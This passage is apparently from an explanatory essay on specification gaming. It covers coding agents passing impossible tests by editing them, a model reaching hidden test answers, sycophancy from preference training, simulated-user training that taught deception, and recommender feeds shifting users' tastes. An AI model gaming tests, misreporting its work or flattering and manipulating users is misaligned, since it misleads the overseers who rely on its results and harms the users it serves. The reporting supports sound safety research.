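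Selection is the clearest case, since the model itself doesn't change and the only operation is picking the highest number. Wahi works through an artificial example with five possible answers. A good answer, with a true quality of 0.9, comes up 16% of the time and gets a score of 0.8. A bad one, with a quality of 0.1, comes up once in 200 tries, and a flaw in the scoring gives it a perfect 1. The scoring also overrates a mediocre answer (quality 0.4, score 0.92), which comes up 3.5% of the time. The other two answers are common and get roughly the scores they deserve. His formula gives these results when a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

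| Answers drawn | How often the bad answer wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With 1,000 draws, the program returns the bad answer almost every time. It is only sorting a list, though the result looks like a determined attack on the scoring system. The rise and fall in quality is the overoptimisation described earlier.

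The paper's evidence from working systems is weaker support for the claim about insight than its arithmetic. Wahi runs no new experiments on language models and draws on published examples, including some from an earlier paper of his own. In one, an automatic procedure rewrote a prompt and another language model judged the results. When one rewrite adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. In another, a system that exploited the scoring passed all 47 contract-analysis cases, while a version that did not exploit it passed 68.1%. These examples show that exploits occur in prompts as well as in weights, but not how often, and Wahi does not present them as a controlled comparison.

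The argument shows that a system can game a measure without representing the flaw in it. A particular system may still represent the flaw, and this is much more plausible for language models that write code than it was for the robot hand.

### Coding agents and impossible tests

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs. Developers usually check its work with unit tests, short programs that compare the code's output with the right answer. Passing the tests is a proxy for working code, but an agent can also pass by changing the tests, or by writing code that gives the expected answers without solving the problem.

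Researchers had trouble measuring how often this happens, because a pass looks the same either way. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected answer, so that a function that ought to return 4 would have to return 5. In the "conflicting" version, they added a test that contradicted one already there. The prompt told the model to follow the written instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if it found that the tests were flawed. A model that did as it was told would therefore score zero, and the pass rate is the rate of cheating. (Cheating is the researchers' word for the behaviour. The rate carries no information about motive.)

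On 349 tasks that involved repairing real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On 103 self-contained programming problems, it cheated in only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Claude models mostly edited the tests despite the instruction, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of workarounds, some of which left the test files untouched.

The rates changed a great deal with the set-up. The results below are all for conflicting tests.

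| Change | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Self-contained problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | Software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

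Conflicting instructions do not fully explain the cheating. The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, and it could not do both. The next version dropped the demand to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the self-contained problems. The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to the two OpenAI models. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but worsened results on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only maintained ordinary performance but blocked only the exploits that relied on editing.

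The rates also come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often everyday coding work involves an exploit. Zhong and colleagues found some exploits in ordinary benchmark runs too, when they read transcripts that a monitoring model had flagged. On the software repairs, monitors missed 35% to 58% of known cases. In one of these, the agent had justified its code as backward compatibility, a normal concern in software. The researchers could not tell whether the agent had made up the excuse or misunderstood the task.

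Training on the task itself selected for the robot hand's exploit, but these agents were not being trained on the altered tests. Earlier training on code that rewarded passing tests plausibly strengthened habits that carried over, though *ImpossibleBench* did not test this.

### When cheating swamps the measurement

In June 2026, specification gaming interfered with an attempt to measure a new model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

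METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software, at least as far as METR could detect. In some runs it got at hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. The estimate of its ability then depended on how METR scored those runs:

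| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same runs. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as failures may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend, METR believed that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing systems.

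METR cautions that prompts and task wording affect the rate, which fits the results from *ImpossibleBench*. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication because METR had seen confidential information, but METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

A time horizon is itself a proxy for what a model can do. People use such figures to decide how much to worry about a model, and here specification gaming made the figure less reliable.

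### Whether more capable systems game more

Krakovna and colleagues expected specification gaming to become more of a problem as algorithms improved. If the specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may end up closer to what the designer wanted. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise predicted that rewards would get harder to specify correctly as systems produced more complex outputs.

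In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the first systematic test of specification gaming. They built nine flawed rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained models of different sizes on each reward. In five of the nine cases, larger models earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly when models reached a certain size and switched to a different kind of behaviour.

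In one of the traffic tasks, the policy controlled cars joining a highway. The aim was a short average journey time, but the reward was average speed. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged, which kept the average speed higher. For example, if 19 cars are on the highway at 25 metres per second and a car on the ramp merges, slowing everyone to 22, the average is 22. If that car stays stopped on the ramp, the average is 23.75, but the car never completes its journey.

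Some of the five cases are less clear. In the COVID simulation, the flawed reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier and did better on both health and the economy. By Krakovna's test, that looks less like an exploit than like good performance on an incompletely specified task. In Riverraid, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger models flew better, survived longer and also scored more points in the game. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and collected reward for staying there.

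More recent results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In *ImpossibleBench*, stronger models generally cheated more on the software repairs. The agents were also more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easy, possibly because an exploit also takes some understanding of the code. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. And if METR was right that GPT-5.6 Sol was not much more capable than its rivals, capability alone can't explain why it cheated more than they did.

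According to Wahi, we should not expect a simple rule, because the result depends on whether a system can produce the behaviour that the score overrates. In a second version of his example, the flawed score favours the most common answer, which is worthless. Picking the higher-scoring of just two answers then cuts average quality from 0.31 to 0.18, so even a very weak optimiser does harm.

The evidence best fits the view that a model's ability to find exploits is separate from its tendency to use them. The ability seems to grow with general skill. The tendency depends on training and on details as small as one sentence in the prompt or whether the model has a way to stop. Developers can change these without making the model less capable.

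They could also limit the model's capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting optimisation power for this reason, and notes that the recorded exploits have typically been benign. A smaller model would have been the better choice in Pan's traffic task, but in Riverraid it would have been worse at everything the designers cared about. Nobody could have told these cases apart in advance without an independent measure of the true objective.

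## Chat models trained on user approval

People who rate a chatbot's answers may like an answer because it is right or because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. For example, a sycophantic model might call a weak business plan brilliant, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it.

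*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where a model endorses something that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Agreement alone isn't enough, since users are often right. Inappropriate agreement is harder to measure than agreement, because someone has to judge every claim the user makes.

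### How training amplifies a small preference

According to the usual explanation, raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns this, and training then pushes the chat model towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. In the ideal case, RLHF with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by

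e^(βr)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure.

Suppose a user says something false, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement then earns about 0.2 more reward than correction. If all agreeing answers get the same reward, and all corrections do too, the model ends up agreeing this often:

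| β | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

The raters' preference is equally slight in every row, but strong optimisation turns it into near-certain agreement with the falsehood, or almost no agreement if the raters lean the other way. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the falsehood only once in 1,000 times, β = 10 would raise the rate to less than 1%.

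Rewards vary from answer to answer. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards that agree with the user can make sycophancy more common, even if corrections receive higher rewards on average.

To test how often reward models favour agreement over correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling produced more sycophancy as n grew, and on the others it produced less.

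The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may share the misconception. Chatbot users do this when they press thumbs-up.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early search for such a preference in real data. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

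The researchers then analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6%, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

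Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta looked at three collections of human choices between pairs of answers and used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less agreeable one. The two answers were equally agreeable in most pairs in two of the collections, and in the largest group of pairs in the third.

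| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right, which is reasonable, but a model trained on such data could still learn to agree with users in general. The large gap for bad moral claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, though the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, which might explain the gap instead.

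### Sycophancy before preference training

Even if raters prefer agreement, their choices may not be the main source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, which reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured. Some forms increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

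*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each stage of training. It measured whether a model abandoned correct answers under pressure, adopted the user's opinions, or validated users who asked for personal advice. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered sycophancy in four and left one unchanged. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, every score was already at least 92% of its later value.

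OLMo 3 sided with the user's opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training. This increased to 93.5% after further reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards and no human raters, the largest single rise after fine-tuning.

These results are strong evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these three models, but weaker evidence about larger commercial models. Frontier models that had themselves gone through preference training also wrote many of the example answers, so raters' tastes may have reached the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues could not check this, but they found that the preferred answers in all three models' training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

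### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming more sycophantic involved ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update intended to make GPT-4o's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

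By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It published a fuller account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added the reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

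Adding one signal can weaken another simply because the total reward is a weighted sum. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest criticism 2 points above flattery, and users' ratings score flattery 5 points above the criticism. If ratings have 10% of the weight, the criticism wins by 1.3 points. At 30%, flattery wins by 0.1, although neither signal has changed. (OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.)

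OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports how much sycophancy rose or what happened when engineers removed one change at a time, so they don't establish that the thumbs-up ratings caused all of the increase. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified it. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

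Later evidence on memory is stronger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were invented, so these figures don't measure how often memory causes trouble in ordinary chats.

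OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations for approving launches tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users, people seemed to like the update. Such tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they probably had the same bias as the new reward signal.

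Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the experts who tested the update did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about the update's tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

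OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction is still user approval, but users judge it after they have had time to discover that advice was bad.

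### Training on simulated users

User ratings were only one part of GPT-4o's reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already tested training a model on user ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, talk to users simulated by language models. The simulated users rated its answers, the researchers trained it on those ratings, and the cycle repeated.

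| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on a risky act | The user trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To support even extreme views |

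The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the method explored only through random variation in the model's answers. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

At first, all the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful answers. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths, so later experiments reduced the share of such users to as little as 2%. The background text described these susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the text didn't mention that the susceptible users were gullible.

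Suppose a good rating is worth 1 and a bad rating −1. Susceptible users give good ratings to encouragement and bad ratings to sound advice, and everyone else does the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 0.96 for giving everyone sound advice, −0.96 for encouraging everyone, and 1 for tailoring the answer to the user. Tailoring raises the average by only 0.04 over sound advice, but it raises the rating by 2 in every conversation with a susceptible user. Training can pick up that difference if those users' messages have something in common. Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about which of them will judge its answer.

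The researchers tried two main remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety data into training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

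Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect any change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users because repeated rounds of training and feedback with real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Simulated users can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, how clearly those people's messages would identify them, or whether they would later regret their ratings. The researchers chose the 2% figure rather than estimating it. They also picked settings where they expected trouble, and conceded that the one involving risky acts was unrealistic. Their results support the narrower conclusion that if a few users reward harmful answers and something in their messages sets them apart, training on user ratings can produce a model that harms those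 users and treats the rest well.

### Effects on people who ask for advice

Experiments have tested how sycophantic answers affect the people who receive them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder reported one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home from such parks. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park.

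The published article covers three experiments with 2,405 participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title describes two of them, with 1,604 participants, in detail. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, imagined themselves as the narrator, and read an AI answer that either endorsed or criticised the narrator's actions. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

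| Effect of sycophantic answers, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Repair included apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, but those effects came from a single conversation. They also held across personality types and attitudes to AI. One possible reason for the effects is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

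Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the answers that left people less willing to apologise.

These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also compared sycophantic answers with critical ones rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may be because critical answers made people more willing to make amends. The "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated willingness to return, which is much milder than what the word usually means.

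Some people blame chatbots for far worse outcomes. Yang and colleagues cite a December 2025 Associated Press report about a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over ChatGPT's alleged role in a murder-suicide in Connecticut. These experiments can't support or refute that allegation, because the researchers chose fairly low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

### Warmth without false agreement

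Many users want a warm chatbot, and making models cold would be a poor remedy for sycophancy, which depends on what a model endorses rather than on its tone. "You were exhausted, and I can see why you snapped, but your sister deserves an apology" is warm but not sycophantic. A model that responds to a dangerous falsehood with a flat "Yes, that's correct" is being sycophantic without any warmth.

The experiments suggest that the endorsement causes most of the harm. In the study of imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the answers sounded human or machine-like, and the effects of sycophancy appeared in both styles.

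A true answer can also be the one people prefer. Sharma and colleagues compared corrections of common misconceptions with highly persuasive sycophantic answers. When the correction gave no explanation, the Claude 2 reward model preferred the sycophantic answer 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, although it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably on harder topics.

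It is hard to train a model to be warm without also making it too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained a small model on 20 values they had picked as likely to cause sycophancy. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the instructions favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. They also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

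Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward only when an answer agrees with a false claim, so that training can still reward a kind tone. In the worked example above, where raters slightly preferred agreement, a penalty of 0.2 would exactly cancel that preference and keep agreement at 30%. They have not trained a model this way. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with falsehoods, and a model under strong optimisation could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a claim through selective framing without saying it is true.

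## Recommender systems trained on engagement, and whether they change their users

A social media feed is a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles to show each person. It gets feedback on everything it shows, whereas ChatGPT's users rate only an occasional answer. When engineers train a recommender system on clicks, it can raise its score by learning what people like, but it could also do so by changing what they like. Stuart Russell argues that social media feeds have learned to change what people like.

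### Russell's argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The system learns a policy that maximises clicks over the long run.
2. What people see changes what they later want to click on.
3. Some tastes are easier to predict or satisfy than others, so people who have them click more.
4. Training can find a series of items that moves people from one taste to another.

If all four are true, training will favour a policy that shifts users towards the tastes that bring the most clicks. Russell doesn't claim that anyone planned this. In his World Economic Forum interview, he gave the companies some benefit of the doubt and called polarisation a by-product, but added that there is pressure not to change an algorithm that is profitable.

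The system also doesn't need to understand what a person is. Russell says it represents each user by a "click history", a record of perhaps the last 1,000 items shown and whether the user clicked on each one.

Russell said that algorithms had learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". He called the evidence from real platforms suggestive but "not conclusive". The companies hold records that could settle the question. He put these at trillions of events a week and noted that even Facebook's oversight board has no access to them. He also said that producers of clickbait and disinformation exploit the feeds. Their content could polarise users even if the algorithms had not learned to do so.

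### How shifting a user can pay

Suppose a feed will make 100 recommendations to one user and can choose between ordinary and provocative items. The user clicks on 50% of ordinary items and, at first, 40% of provocative ones. After seeing ten provocative items, the user acquires a taste for them and clicks on 80%. On average, showing only ordinary items yields 50 clicks, and showing only provocative items yields 76 (4 from the first ten and 72 from the other 90).

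| Recommendations | Clicks, ordinary items only | Clicks, provocative items only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 7 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 76 |

Shifting the user yields one fewer click on average over the first ten recommendations, but more clicks in total once there are at least 14. A system that optimizes only for the next click would never start shifting the user, because doing so lowers the chance of that click from 50% to 40%. For a system that also optimizes for later clicks, the choice depends on γ, the weight on later rewards. If the recommendations go on indefinitely, shifting the user produces a higher weighted total whenever γ is above about 0.87.

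Reinforcement learning can find this strategy by trial and error. One standard method, Q-learning, repeatedly updates an estimate of the total future reward from each choice in each situation. Here a situation consists only of the number of provocative items the user has seen and the number of recommendations left. Early in training the system chooses at random, and some users happen to see ten provocative items. Those users then click more often, so the estimates for their situation rise. Any choice that leads to a situation with a high estimate gets a higher estimate too, so the increase spreads back to a count of nine, then eight, and eventually zero. At that point the system starts showing provocative items to new users, although it has stored only counts and estimates.

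The 80% is invented, but over 100 recommendations, shifting the user increases total clicks as long as the later click rate is above about 51%. At 52%, the total is 50.8 clicks instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves one user's total by about 5 clicks in either direction, so nobody could see the effect in a single user's history. But comparing two groups of about 600 users would usually reveal it, and a large platform has many millions of users.

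A person's click rate can rise without any change in their values. Someone who discovers a new comedy channel will probably click on its next video because they now know about something they would have liked all along. Russell makes the stronger claim that feeds can change people's beliefs, preferences and opinions.

### Simulated feeds that plan ahead

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. Such a shift can be useful. For example, a program that warns drivers of collisions makes collisions rarer, and so makes its own predictions wrong. In a feed, the shift can come from changes in individual users' tastes or in the mix of users. If inflammatory posts drive moderate people away, the remaining audience is more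 extreme even though nobody has changed their mind.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a feed that plans ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation also includes a simple form of polarisation, in which seeing a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

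In one simulation, a Q-learning system was trained on five users with different political leanings. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist posts in roughly the first quarter of its recommendations, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user could not be polarised in the simulation, and the system mostly recommended what that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in the training.

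Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define it by comparing the actual policy with the one the same training would produce if recommendations had no effect on anyone's tastes. If the two policies would recommend different things in at least one situation, the actual policy exploits user tampering. The definition refers only to the policy's behavior and the causes of that behavior, so it applies whether or not the system intends anything.

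A much cruder strategy got about as many clicks by choosing sources at random for the first third of the recommendations and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Polarising users therefore gained the system very few extra clicks, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy.

Russell himself worked on another simulation, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It represented a user's preference as a direction, like a compass bearing. Users' preferences started near 130° and, following a model from economics, drifted towards ones that suited what the users expected to see. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a feed could get more engagement from users with those preferences.

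A system trained for long-term engagement pushed users strongly into one region, and a system trained only for immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less far. With random recommendations, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for having no feed, users drifted in the opposite direction. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

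| Preferences used to judge the items | Trained for immediate engagement | Trained for long-term engagement | Long-term, with a penalty for shifting users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences the user would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system looks best when judged by the preferences users ended up with, which are the only ones an engagement score can reflect. The things it got them to choose were worth about nothing by their original preferences. The penalty in the last column fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

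In both simulations, the researchers assumed that exposure changes users' tastes and that some tastes lead to more engagement. They tested whether a system trained in the ordinary way would learn to shift users toward those tastes, and it did, with a handful of possible actions and simple simulated users. Real feeds choose among a vast number of posts, and their users are much more complex. Carroll and colleagues also say that they chose a setting where manipulation would increase engagement, and that not every real setting will be like this.

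### Feeds that only predict the next click

Many deployed feeds rank posts without accounting for how those posts will affect the user's later behaviour. X's feed, for example, ranks them by predicted engagement.

This is a serious objection to the premise that feeds maximise clicks over the long run, but it doesn't apply to every platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning in their recommendations, and Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube and Meta that improved results on real services. However, a platform may use reinforcement learning for part of its recommendations without optimising the whole feed for long-term results.

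Krueger and colleagues reply differently, arguing that even if a learner is short-sighted, something outside it may select for long-term results. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't, and they show that changing the training procedure can reveal it without changing the reward.

In one of their tests, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its current reward by ½ and lowers its next reward by 1, so always defecting averages −½ per step, while always cooperating averages 0. The researchers set γ to 0 so that only the immediate reward counted, and with ordinary training the learner defected, as they intended.

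They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies the copies' settings. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored higher and the outer loop copied them. In large populations cooperation often took over, even though each learner still trained only on the immediate reward.

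Setting γ to 0 sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a short-sighted Q-learning system kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were high. As a result, it overestimated the reward from cooperating.

Cooperating in this game is harmless, but like shifting a user's interests, it means taking a small loss now for a larger gain later. Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed in which a simple network predicts which article a user will click on. They assumed that seeing an article always increases interest in its topic and that users become less loyal when the feed shows them things they don't care about. With an outer loop, the networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The audience typically collapsed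 to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation's design made some shift inevitable. The outer loop increased it, but only for networks that were already more than 60% accurate.

A company that tests rival versions of its feed is also running an outer loop. Suppose that neither of two versions plans ahead, but one happens to recommend more provocative items. In the worked example, the provocative version would lose a test lasting 13 recommendations but win one lasting 100. If the company kept the winner of the longer test, its feed would change its users, although no part of the software looks ahead.

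How often this happens depends on how strongly the company selects. In the experiments, the effect was more common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying. A company that compares two or three versions over several weeks selects much more weakly. The result is therefore evidence against the claim that short-sighted feeds can't learn to shift their users, but it doesn't show that real feeds have done so.

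The researchers also tried rotating learners through copies of the environment so that none of them benefited from changes it had caused. This remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

### What engagement ranking amplifies

Simulations can't show how feeds have affected real users. Field studies provide evidence on three claims that people often conflate: that feeds amplify divisive posts, that seeing those posts changes people's attitudes, and that feeds make their users more predictable. A feed could amplify angry posts for years without changing its users' tastes.

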